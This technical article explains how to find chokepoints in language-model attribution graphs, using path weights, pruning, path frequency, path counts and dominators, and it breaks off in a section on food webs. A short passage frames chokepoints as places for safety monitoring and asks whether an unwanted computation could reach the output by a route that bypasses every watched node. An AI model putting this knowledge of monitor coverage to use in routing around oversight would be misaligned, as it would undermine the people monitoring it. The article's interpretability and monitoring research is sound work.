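# Finding chokepoints in a model's computation: path counts, dominators, vertex cuts and betweenness centrality

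## What an attribution graph shows, and what it means for a node to be unavoidable

Interpretability researchers use attribution graphs to explain a language model's inner workings in terms a person can follow. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the computation, and its arrows record how strongly each piece contributed to later ones. Researchers often look in these graphs for chokepoints, which are nodes that most or all of the influence passes through on its way from the prompt to the output. A chokepoint looks like a good place to intervene, because a change there should change the answer, and a good place to monitor, because anything important should pass through it. Graph theory has several exact definitions of a chokepoint, and they pick out different nodes. A node that meets one of these definitions in the graph may still not be a chokepoint in the model.

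*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the form of attribution graph that most later work uses. It presents graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that extended the method to open models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that also take images as input, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images.

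### Building the graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector twice, first through an attention step that brings in information from earlier positions, then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position on its own.

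The MLP is the hard part to read. Its neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things each, and on any given input a great many of them are active. So the first step is to replace each MLP with a transcoder, a separate component that researchers train to turn the same input into nearly the same output by way of features. A feature is a direction or unit that tends to stand for one recognisable thing and is active on few inputs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the transcoder for one layer as

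$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the input to the MLP, $z$ is the list of feature activations, $f$ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and $\tilde{h}'$ approximates the MLP's true output $h'$. The transcoders Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. Training rewards an accurate output and penalises large activations, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token.

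Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all the layers after it. This choice affects the number of nodes in the graph. For an analogy prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. Seven candidate chokepoints in one graph therefore correspond to a single step in another graph of the same model.

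Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped their largest one into the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of their test prompts, which they had chosen to exclude easy cases. To correct the mismatch for the prompt under study, at every layer and position they take the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output and add it back as a constant. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain what produced the error, so influence appears to start there.

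Next, researchers record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the denominators that normalise the vectors between steps from the original run, and treat them as constants, because both depend nonlinearly on the input. As a result, the graph can show which information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aims to fill this gap.

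What remains is a stand-in that gives exactly the original model's output on this one prompt, and in which each feature's input depends linearly on the activations of earlier features. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input changes per unit of that activation. The linear weight $w$ adds up every route between the two that touches no other feature, including routes through the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from a target yields all its incoming edges. Because everything is linear, those edges add up to the target's input exactly, with no approximation beyond the freezing itself.

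The finished graph runs from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes, through the active features, to one or more logits, which are the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens. Influence only runs forward, so the graph has no cycles. Each graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of a joint review, compare such graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general.

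### Path weights and their sum

An edge represents only direct influence. Much of a token's contribution to the answer passes through several features in turn, so it is more natural to study paths than single edges. A path's weight is the product of its edge weights.

A small invented graph will serve for all the calculations to come. It has a source $s$ (say, a token in the prompt), a target $t$ (the logit of the answer) and four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its eight edges are s→a 1.0, s→b 0.5, a→c 0.8, b→c 0.4, c→t 1.0, a→t 0.1, b→d 0.6 and d→t −0.5. The negative edge means that $d$ suppresses the answer. The edge a→t is a shortcut edge, one that carries influence around an intermediate node, in this case $c$. Four paths lead from $s$ to $t$:

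| Path | Product | Path weight |
|---|---|---|
| s–a–c–t | 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.80 |
| s–b–c–t | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.20 |
| s–b–d–t | 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5) | −0.15 |
| s–a–t | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.95 |

The weights in this example are changes per unit of the source, the $w$ of the formula above, and $s$ has an activation of 1. The features then have the values $a$ = 1.0, $b$ = 0.5, $c$ = 1.0 and $d$ = 0.3, and $t$ is 0.95, which equals the total of the paths. The two are always equal in a linear network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) derives the corresponding result for ordinary networks with on-off neurons, where the signed sum over paths equals a neuron's value and any path through an inactive neuron contributes zero.

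Unlike in the example, each edge in a real attribution graph already contains its source's activation. Multiplying the edges from $s$ to a feature $u$ and from $u$ to $t$ therefore gives $a_s w_{s \to u} \cdot a_u w_{u \to t}$, which includes $u$'s activation one time too many. Dividing each edge by the total input of the node it enters corrects this. The first edge then becomes the fraction of $u$'s input that came from $s$. If $u$ is active and we ignore constant terms, that fraction times the edge from $u$ to $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to u} w_{u \to t}$, as the chain rule requires. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing facts stored in language models, multiplies the undivided scores, so its sums give extra weight to paths through strongly active features.

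Listing paths soon becomes hopeless. Ten fully connected layers of a hundred features each already contain $10^{20}$ of them. Matrix powers give the sum without the list. Write the edge weights into a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entry of $A^2$ for the pair $(t, s)$ is

$$(A^2)_{t,s} = \sum_u A_{t,u} A_{u,s}$$

which is the summed weight of all two-edge paths from $s$ to $t$. $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. In the example the $(t, s)$ entry is 0 in $A$ itself, since no edge joins the two directly, 0.10 in $A^2$ (the path through the shortcut edge) and 0.85 in $A^3$. From $A^4$ onwards every entry is zero. Adding all the powers gives the total path weight between every pair of nodes:

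$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Liu and colleagues prove this closed form on the condition that the norm of $A$ is below 1. That condition is unnecessary for an attribution graph because the graph has no cycles. Its paths therefore have a maximum length, so some power of $A$ is zero and the series stops, a reason that also appears in their appendix. In the example, $A^4 = 0$, so the closed form holds: $(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + A^3) = I - A^4 = I$.

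The same matrix gives the weight that passes through any single node $v$, as the product $B_{v,s} B_{t,v}$. This weight is 0.90 for $a$, 0.05 for $b$, 1.00 for $c$ and −0.15 for $d$. The total is 0.95, so $c$ would have a share of 105 per cent, which is a good reason not to treat signed sums as shares. The figure for $b$ is also misleading, because two of the four paths run through $b$ and their weights, 0.20 and −0.15, nearly cancel.

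Absolute values avoid both problems. The absolute path weights add up to 1.25, of which 80 per cent passes through $c$, 72 per cent through $a$, 28 per cent through $b$ and 12 per cent through $d$. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one path can contain several of the features. But absolute weights don't distinguish a node that promotes the answer from one that suppresses it, and their total no longer equals the output. They are suited to measuring how much weight passes through a node, while signed weights are suited to measuring the node's net contribution to the output.

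### Pruning

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph readable by removing nodes and edges of low influence, which are identified using the matrix $B$.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and compute $B$ from the result. A node's influence is its entry in the row of $B$ for the output logit, or a probability-weighted average of its entries if there are several logits. They keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of the node it enters, and keep enough of the highest-scoring edges to account for about 98 per cent of the total score. They say they chose both thresholds by hand.

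If we first multiply each edge in the example by its source's activation, the recipe gives influences of 0.80 for $c$, 0.72 for $a$, 0.28 for $b$ and 0.12 for $d$. These match the absolute path shares because no feature in the example has inputs of opposite sign. When a feature's inputs partly cancel, the scaling divides by more than its net input, so the two sets of figures differ. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, it would raise $c$ to 0.91 and leave $d$ with no influence.

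On real graphs, the default thresholds typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the number of edges by a factor of about five hundred. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. Across these thresholds, completeness, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58.

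Other implementations prune differently. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge whose absolute weight is below a small constant, regardless of whether the edge leads anywhere. Hanna and colleagues let the user choose the thresholds, and the sample code in their paper sets the edge threshold at 0.95, not 0.98. In the example, with all the nodes in place, a threshold of 0.98 keeps all eight edges, while 0.95 deletes only the shortcut edge a→t. Pruning removes weak edges first, and a weak edge may be the only evidence that influence can get around a node.

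### Three claims in the word "bottleneck"

Calling a node a bottleneck may mean that much of the influence passes through it, that all of it does, or that changing the node changes the output. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Carrying much of the influence is a matter of degree, and $c$, which carries 80 per cent, is a clear case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph contained a group of features for Texas, an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features, so they carried a good deal of the influence but not all of it.

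A node is unavoidable in the strict sense only if it carries all the influence from a chosen source to a chosen target, meaning that every path between them passes through it. This depends on the shape of the graph and not on the size of the weights, so one path that misses the node makes it avoidable, whether that path has weight 0.001 or 0.8. No feature in the example is unavoidable, because $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie on two of the four paths and $d$ lies on one. The condition is also hard to meet in real graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

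The claim that changing a node changes the output is about the model, so we test it by intervening in the model. One common intervention is ablation, which removes a node's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered Sacramento. So the Texas step affected the answer, whether or not a shortcut bypasses it.

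Addition is an even clearer example of how a node can matter without being unavoidable. On the prompt 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit and the rough size of the sum along parallel paths. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of the first number, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The magnitude features kept the tens digit correct. They call necessity a somewhat restrictive notion because parallel mechanisms can each be important even when none is strictly required.

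A node that carries much of the traffic may have little effect on the output, and a node that carries little may still matter. In the example, $b$ lies on paths that make up 28 per cent of the absolute weight, but setting it to zero only lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.90. Hanna and Ameisen measured both quantities for the same features in the Qwen-3 models. Given a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the planned word is "accountant". Features for the planned word did not carry a large part of the total flow from the prompt to the logits, but setting them to zero made the models worse at producing "an". It made almost no difference on prompts where the correct article was "a".

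In the linear graph, setting an unavoidable node to zero removes the source's entire contribution to the target, because every path between them passes through that node. This changes the target's value unless the contribution was already zero. Ablating the same node in the model may not have this effect, because attention patterns can change when they aren't held fixed, and later layers sometimes compensate for the ablated part, which is called self-repair.

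### Four measures and two questions

Four measures from graph theory and related fields make these ideas precise enough to compute. Path frequency is the share of the $k$ strongest paths that contain a given node. A dominator is a node that lies on every path from a chosen source to a chosen target. A minimum vertex cut is a smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no path from source to target, so it applies even when removing a single node is not enough. Betweenness centrality scores a node by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes.

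We can judge these measures by how well each predicts the effect of an intervention and by how well it suits safety monitoring. Someone who ablates the top-ranked node wants the output to change, and wants to know roughly by how much before running the experiment. Safety monitoring involves watching a few nodes for signs of an unwanted computation. In that case, the size of the effect matters less than whether the computation could reach the output by a route that avoids every watched node.

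## Counting how often a node appears on the strongest paths

Path frequency is the most direct of the four measures. A researcher traces the $k$ strongest paths from the chosen inputs to the output and counts how many of them pass through each node. A node is called a bottleneck if it appears on more than a chosen share of these paths, say 60 or 80 per cent.

Counting how often a node appears on the strongest paths is a working practice without an established name. No published paper on attribution graphs appears to use it to label features as bottlenecks. The most similar method comes from network science. In *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016) scored each part of a system by the number of input-to-output paths through it, then looked for the few parts that together cover nearly all the paths. They applied this to software, metabolism and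 citations between US Supreme Court cases.

Counting how often a node appears on the strongest paths takes little compute, and a person can read each path as a sequence of steps, which is hard to do with a table of scores. Because the list starts with the strongest paths, a node that carries nearly everything can still count as a chokepoint when a weak path bypasses it. The top few paths can also be fairly stable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds attribution graphs from pieces of a model's weights instead of transcoder features. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", its small graph for the word "her" had two main pathways. The pieces on them were almost exactly the ones that dominated the top two pathways of a much larger graph, which was pruned by a different rule.

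### From greedy search to whole graphs

Path tracing with transcoders goes back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). Its greedy search starts from the output, or from a feature of interest, and scores the contribution of every earlier feature. The search keeps the $N$ strongest partial paths, extends each one step further back, and repeats both steps. A second algorithm merges the surviving paths into one graph and adds up their attributions, guarding against double counting, but it doesn't calculate what share of the paths each feature is on.

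A greedy search can miss strong paths because it drops partial paths before it reaches their remaining edges. In the example graph with $N = 2$, a backward search from $t$ finds the two strongest paths, s–a–c–t (0.80) and s–b–c–t (0.20). After two steps, a forward search from $s$ has partial paths including s–a–c (0.80), s–b–d (0.30) and s–b–c (0.20). It drops s–b–c, so its second path is s–b–d–t, whose absolute weight is only 0.15. The path frequency of $c$ is therefore 100 per cent in the backward search but 50 per cent in the forward search.

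An exact search avoids this with little extra computation. It goes through the nodes in order from $s$ and keeps the $k$ strongest partial paths into each node, instead of $N$ for the whole graph. This never discards a path that belongs in the final list, because extending the partial paths into a node by the same continuation multiplies their strengths by the same factor, so the $k$ strongest remain stronger than the others.

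Methods for listing the best paths long predate transcoders. *k-best enumeration* (2014), a survey, cites a general method from 1959 and one for acyclic networks from 1980. *Optimal Algorithms for Ranked Enumeration of Answers to Full Conjunctive Queries* (2019) traces many of the complications in this literature to cycles, which attribution graphs don't have. *Enumeration of Enumeration Algorithms* (2016) lists a method for directed graphs that takes time proportional to $k$ times the number of edges. For 100 paths in a pruned graph of 50,000 edges, that product is five million, which a laptop can handle easily.

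Researchers have stopped using path search to build the graph. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) already isolated a subgraph in a single backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs follow essentially the same core logic as those of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, but they compute the whole graph and then prune it. Readers then trace key paths themselves in an interactive display.

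Later work follows the same order, with limits on size. Hanna and Ameisen compute edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. They trace back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability but no more than ten. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) keeps the features that explain 80 per cent of the effect on the output and the edges that explain 95 per cent of what remains.

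A paper may still describe the older method while using newer software. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes building its graphs by greedy path-finding, but a footnote gives the open-source circuit-tracer library as the implementation. To detect reasoning errors, the paper computes many structural measures on those graphs, including density and betweenness centrality. Path frequency isn't among the measures it describes.

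### How the share moves with the cutoff

In the example, the four paths in order of absolute weight are s–a–c–t (0.80), s–b–c–t (0.20), s–b–d–t (0.15) and s–a–t (0.10). The path frequencies are:

| Node | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 | Share of absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 72% |
| b | 0% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 28% |
| c | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
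| d | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 12% |

With $k = 2$, the result looks right because $c$ is the only node on both paths. With $k = 3$, $b$ ties with $c$, although $b$ carries 28 per cent of the weight and removing it barely changes the output. With all four paths, $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie. If we call any node on more than 60 per cent of the counted paths a bottleneck, the bottlenecks are $a$ and $c$ at $k = 1$, $c$ alone at $k = 2$, $b$ and $c$ at $k = 3$, and none at $k = 4$.

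The problem with path frequency is that it uses strength only to choose which paths to list. A listed path with a weight of 0.15 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.80.

Whether $a$ or $b$ counts as a bottleneck at $k = 3$ also depends on whether we rank paths by signed or absolute weight. If we use signed weight, the negative path s–b–d–t drops to last place and s–a–t replaces it in the top three. Then $a$ ties with $c$ at 67 per cent and $b$ falls to 33 per cent.

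The graph doesn't determine $k$ or the threshold, so we have to choose them. It is somewhat better to choose $k$ so that the listed paths cover a stated share of the total absolute weight, since we can calculate that total without listing every path. In the example the top two paths cover 80 per cent, which makes $k = 2$ defensible. In a large graph the top hundred paths might cover very little, and then we can learn almost nothing about the rest of the influence from their path frequencies. We still have to choose the coverage level. Sabrin and Dovrolis needed a similar threshold for the share of paths that their core nodes had to cover. They set it at 80 per cent for software, 85 for metabolism and 95 for court citations, in each case just before their measure of the hourglass shape dropped.

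Citation researchers have met the same problem with a single path in main path analysis, which looks for the chain of citations that best represents how a field developed. In *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, Price and Evans (2025) tested the technique on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones. They concluded that using one path is unnecessarily restrictive, because many near-optimal paths highlight different key nodes. They recommend selecting a "basket" of nodes on or near the best paths.

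A version of this for attribution graphs would score each node by the strongest single path through it. In the example, $a$ and $c$ score 0.80, $b$ scores 0.20 and $d$ scores 0.15. This method needs no $k$, and it clearly separates the two nodes on the main route from the other two. But it can't distinguish $a$ from $c$, and a node that carries many moderate paths scores no higher than a node that carries only one of the same strength.

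### Near-duplicate paths

A transcoder may represent one concept with several features, each of which adds paths to the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the translation of "Kpachoe", the Russian word for red in lookalike Latin letters. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, answered "red". With one transcoder, the pruned graph contained several features whose strongest activations were all on the token "red". Two of them drew on much the same neurons and were active at the same time. With Gemma Scope, another set of transcoders, the pruned graph had only features tied to three individual neurons. The number of "red" nodes, and so the number of paths through them, depended partly on the transcoder.

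Suppose a different transcoder splits $c$ into two features, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each with half of the activation. The output is still 0.95, but s–a–c–t becomes two paths of weight 0.40, which are now the top two. Path frequency at $k = 2$ rises from 50 to 100 per cent for $a$, and $c$, which was at 100 per cent, is replaced by two nodes at 50 per cent each. The split affects shares of absolute weight less, because $a$ stays at 72 per cent while $c_1$ and $c_2$ get 40 per cent each.

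The effect multiplies along a path. If three successive steps each split in two, one route becomes eight, and those eight near-copies can fill most of a top-ten list. Any node on the route that did not split then gets a very high path frequency, because the list contains the same route over and over. (Early nodes gain in a different way, since they simply have more routes ahead of them.)

Sabrin and Dovrolis group nodes that lie on exactly the same set of paths, such as the links of a chain, and count each group once. This helps with features that only pass a signal from layer to layer, but not with $c_1$ and $c_2$, which lie on different paths. The usual remedy for parallel duplicates is to merge similar features into one node before counting, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they draw simplified graphs. Merging restores $c$ to 100 per cent at $k = 2$, but someone has to decide which features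 are similar enough to merge.

### High shares and necessity

Even a path frequency of 100 per cent doesn't show that a node is necessary. At $k = 2$ every listed path contains $c$, but s–b–d–t and s–a–t both avoid it. Any path below the cutoff might avoid the node, so a larger $k$ can show that the node is necessary only if the list then includes every path.

A node's count also depends on which inputs the paths start from. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and had it complete the acronym as "DAG". Their graph shows three main routes, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for its own letter, which feed into features for saying "DAG". If we trace paths only from "Digital", the D features look like a bottleneck. If we list equal numbers of paths from all three words, the D features can be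 on at most a third of them. The "DAG" features would score high either way, but some paths bypass them because the letter features also have direct edges to the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests a readable graph on the prompt "The prince lost his crown", where the original model gave "his" a probability of 0.512. Masking the model down to the pieces in the graph raised the probability to 1.000, and randomly masking the other pieces raised it to 0.998. Adversarially chosen masks lowered it to 0.383. So the graph was enough to produce the answer under favourable conditions, but it missed some of the computation that could affect that answer.

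### Counting every path without listing any

We can remove the cutoff altogether by counting all the paths. Every path through a node $v$ consists of a path from $s$ to $v$ followed by a path from $v$ to $t$. Since the graph has no cycles, any first part can join any second part without visiting a node twice. The number of paths through $v$ is therefore a product:

$$N(v) = N^-(v) \times N^+(v)$$

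Here $N^-(v)$ is the number of paths from $s$ to $v$, and $N^+(v)$ is the number from $v$ to $t$. A forward pass through the graph computes $N^-$, starting with 1 at $s$ and giving each later node the sum of the values of the nodes that feed into it. A backward pass computes $N^+$ the same way, starting with 1 at $t$.

| Node | Paths from s | Paths to t | Paths through the node | Share of all 4 |
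|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| c | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, proved the corresponding formula for edges and extended it to nodes. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of edges, because each edge enters one forward sum and one backward sum. Listing the paths can take exponential time. Batagelj showed that an acyclic graph with $n$ nodes and every possible edge has $2^{n-2}$ paths from its first node to its last. With 55 nodes, as in the pruned acronym graph at the default threshold, that would be about nine quadrillion paths, though real graphs have fewer edges. If there are several inputs, we can add an artificial source with an edge to each of them. Nothing feeds into error nodes, so we have to decide whether to count them as inputs too. Doing so adds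 paths that start partway through the model and can't contain the features before them.

Exact counts ignore the strength of paths, so a node can rank high just because it has many connections. When Sabrin and Dovrolis analysed the code of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, they first removed functions with words such as "log", "debug" and "error" in their names. Those functions had high path counts mostly because many other functions call them, and they were no help in understanding how the program was organised. In an attribution graph, a feature that feeds into almost everything could rank high for the same reason.

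We can account for path strength by running the same two passes with absolute edge weights, multiplying by the weight of each edge before adding. Dividing the results by the total gives the shares of absolute weight in the earlier table, without listing paths or choosing $k$. These shares are a better measure than path frequency of how much influence passes through a node, so the list of top paths is most useful as an aid to reading the graph.

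The unweighted count allows a stricter test. If $N(v)$ equals the total number of paths, every path passes through $v$. The comparison has to use exact integers because path counts quickly become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Batagelj found counts of more than twenty digits in some citation networks. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $10^{20} - 1$ rounds to $10^{20}$, so a node on all but one of $10^{20}$ paths would appear to lie on all of them.

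## Dominators: nodes that lie on every path

Path counts can show whether a node lies on every path from source to target, but computing them involves enormous integers. Compiler researchers have a test that doesn't require counting paths. A compiler represents a program as a control-flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. If every path from the start of the program to block $j$ goes through block $i$, $i$ has always run by the time $j$ begins. Prosser introduced this relation in 1959 and used it to prove that certain reorderings of a program's operations were safe, as Cooper, Harvey and Kennedy recount in *A Simple, Fast Dominance Algorithm*.

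A node $d$ dominates a node $n$ if every path from the source $s$ to $n$ contains $d$. Every node dominates itself, and a dominator of $n$ other than $n$ is called a strict dominator. The source strictly dominates every other node it can reach, so a chokepoint in this sense is a strict dominator of the target other than the source.

The dominators of a node form a chain. If $x$ and $y$ both lie on every path to $n$, one of them always comes first, and it dominates the other. The last strict dominator before $n$ is the immediate dominator of $n$. Linking each node to its immediate dominator produces the dominator tree, with $s$ at the root. A node's ancestors in the tree are its strict dominators, and its descendants are the nodes that $s$ could no longer reach if we removed that node.

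Dominance can also be defined backwards from the output. A node $z$ post-dominates $n$ if every path from $n$ to the exit contains $z$. For a fixed source $s$ and target $t$, the nodes that dominate $t$ are the same ones that post-dominate $s$. For a node in between, the dominator tree shows which nodes its input must pass through, while the post-dominator tree shows which nodes its influence must pass through. Circuit designers use the backward version. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex* (2015) defines dominance towards a logic circuit's output and uses it to break up calculations of how often signals switch. It reports that earlier attempts to use dominators on large circuits had not succeeded, and it looks for pairs of nodes that together block every path.

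### One pass through the graph

Any path to $n$ must arrive through one of $n$'s predecessors, the nodes with an edge into it. A node other than $n$ is therefore on every path to $n$ exactly when it is on every path to every predecessor:

$$\mathrm{Dom}(s) = \{s\}, \qquad \mathrm{Dom}(n) = \{n\} \cup \bigcap_{p \in \mathrm{preds}(n)} \mathrm{Dom}(p)$$

Programs contain loops, so a compiler may reach $n$ before it has the right set for all of $n$'s predecessors. The usual remedy is to start with every set except the source's full and repeat the calculation until nothing changes. Attribution graphs have no cycles. If we take the nodes in an order that follows the edges, every predecessor is finished before we need it, and one pass is enough. In the example graph, the pass gives:

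| Node | Predecessors | Dominators | Immediate dominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | none | s | none |
| a | s | s, a | s |
| b | s | s, b | s |
| c | a, b | s, c | s |
| d | b | s, b, d | b |
| t | a, c, d | s, t | s |

Only $s$ strictly dominates $t$, so the graph has no chokepoint in this sense. In the dominator tree, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $t$ are all attached directly to $s$. The only informative link places $d$ under $b$, because all of $d$'s input comes through $b$.

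We can confirm that $s$ is the only strict dominator of $t$ by finding two paths that share no intermediate node, such as s–a–c–t and s–b–d–t. Such a pair always exists when the source is a target's only strict dominator. *Dominators in Directed Graphs* (Georgiadis and Parotsidis) describes a more general result: any graph has two spanning trees whose paths to each node share only that node's dominators. A researcher who finds no dominator between the source and the target can therefore show a colleague two separate paths instead of asking them to trust the software.

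The choice of algorithm matters more for graphs with cycles. Lengauer and Tarjan (1979), in *A Fast Algorithm for Finding Dominators in a Flowgraph*, use a depth-first search to make a first guess at each node's dominator and then correct it. For $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the simple version takes $O(m \log n)$ time and the more elaborate version takes $O(m\,\alpha(m,n))$, where $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it is effectively a small constant. Georgiadis and Parotsidis list several later algorithms that run in strictly linear time.

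Implementation can matter as much as these bounds. When Cooper and colleagues stored a full set of dominators at each node, their repeated-pass method was up to 900 times slower than their version of Lengauer–Tarjan. They then stored only each node's immediate dominator and intersected the dominator sets of two predecessors by walking up the tree from each until the walks met. This version was faster than Lengauer–Tarjan on graphs with under a thousand nodes, the size compilers usually handle. Most pruned attribution graphs are also in that range.

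An even simpler method works if we care about only one target. *Linear-Time Non-Local Codec Placement for Machine Learning Model Compression* (2026) uses it on subgraphs of a larger graph. After deleting dead ends, whose edges would interfere, the algorithm visits the nodes in order and keeps a list of edges that lead from visited nodes to unvisited ones. If every edge on the list enters the next node, all the paths meet there, so that node is a dominator. A shortcut edge is easy to spot because it stays on the list while the algorithm passes the node it bypasses.

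### One token or all of them

A control-flow graph has a single entry, but influence in an attribution graph starts at many tokens and error nodes. We can choose one token as the source and ask which nodes all of its influence must pass through. On the Dallas prompt, for instance, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut that lets some influence from "Dallas" reach "Austin" without passing through a Texas feature.

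When the source is a single token, the calculation has to ignore nodes the token can't reach, including every error node. Otherwise, it could give an error node a dominator set containing only itself, and the intersection would then remove the real dominators of every node the error node feeds into.

The alternative is to add a super-source, an artificial source joined to every token, as in path counting. A node then dominates the output only if it lies on every path from every token. Apart from the tokens themselves, the dominators are those common to all the single-token analyses, so adding tokens can only remove dominators. One token with its own route to the output is enough to leave none. On the acronym prompt, for example, using a super-source rules out the D features.

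If we also join the super-source to the error nodes, a single error node with a direct edge to the logit means that no intermediate node can dominate the logit. If we leave the error nodes unjoined, a dominator is unavoidable only for the part of the computation that the transcoder reproduces. The graphs in *ADAG* (2026) don't have this problem because their nodes are tokens, individual MLP neurons and logits, and without a transcoder there are no error nodes.

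Near-duplicate features can hide a dominator, since influence can pass through either one. As before, merging them fixes this, and both *ADAG* and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automate the grouping. The merged node dominates the output exactly when every path from the input to the output passes through at least one of its members, which makes the members a vertex cut. Groups that span several layers can create cycles, since influence may leave the group and come back, and one pass may then no longer be enough to find the dominators.

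### One weak edge

Pruning can turn an ordinary node into a dominator. Suppose we measure each edge in the example by the total absolute weight of the paths that use it, and drop every edge below 0.18. This removes a→t, which carries 0.10, and b→d and d→t, which carry 0.15 each. The next weakest edge, b→c, carries 0.20 and survives. Now $c$ is the only predecessor of $t$:

$$\mathrm{Dom}(t) = \{t\} \cup \mathrm{Dom}(c) = \{s, c, t\}$$

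So $c$ is the immediate dominator of $t$. If we put back a→t alone, the set shrinks again:

$$\mathrm{Dom}(t) = \{t\} \cup (\{s,a\} \cap \{s,c\}) = \{s, t\}$$

An edge carrying 8 per cent of the absolute path weight decides whether $c$ is a dominator. Raising the threshold above 0.20 also removes b→c, and $a$ becomes a second dominator. Georgiadis and Parotsidis note that in larger graphs, adding or deleting one edge can change the immediate dominators of many nodes, some of them arbitrarily far from that edge. A dominator found after pruning may not be a dominator in the model itself.

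### What a dominator guarantees

Dominance depends only on the graph, the source and the target, with no other parameters to choose. Two researchers who start from the same graph, source and target must therefore get the same answer, which isn't true of path frequency. Near-duplicate features elsewhere on the route don't change the result. If $a$ became ten similar features in the pruned example, $c$ would still dominate $t$.

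Dominance also supports the claim that a feature is necessary, at least within the linear graph, whereas a high share of the influence does not. The dominator tree shows, for each feature, which other features would lose all input from the source if that feature were removed, so a researcher can see how much of the computation depends on it.

Dominance is a yes-or-no property, so a node on almost every path is treated the same as a node on very few. In the full example, neither $c$ nor $d$ dominates $t$, so we can't use dominance to determine which matters more. But setting $c$ to zero lowers the output from 0.95 to −0.05, while setting $d$ to zero raises it to 1.10.

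### Removing species from food webs

No published study appears to have compared dominators in attribution graphs with the effects of ablation. The best comparable evidence comes from ecology. In a food web, edges run from each species to the species that eat it. If a species disappears, any consumer with no other food also dies out, and ecologists call these losses secondary extinctions.

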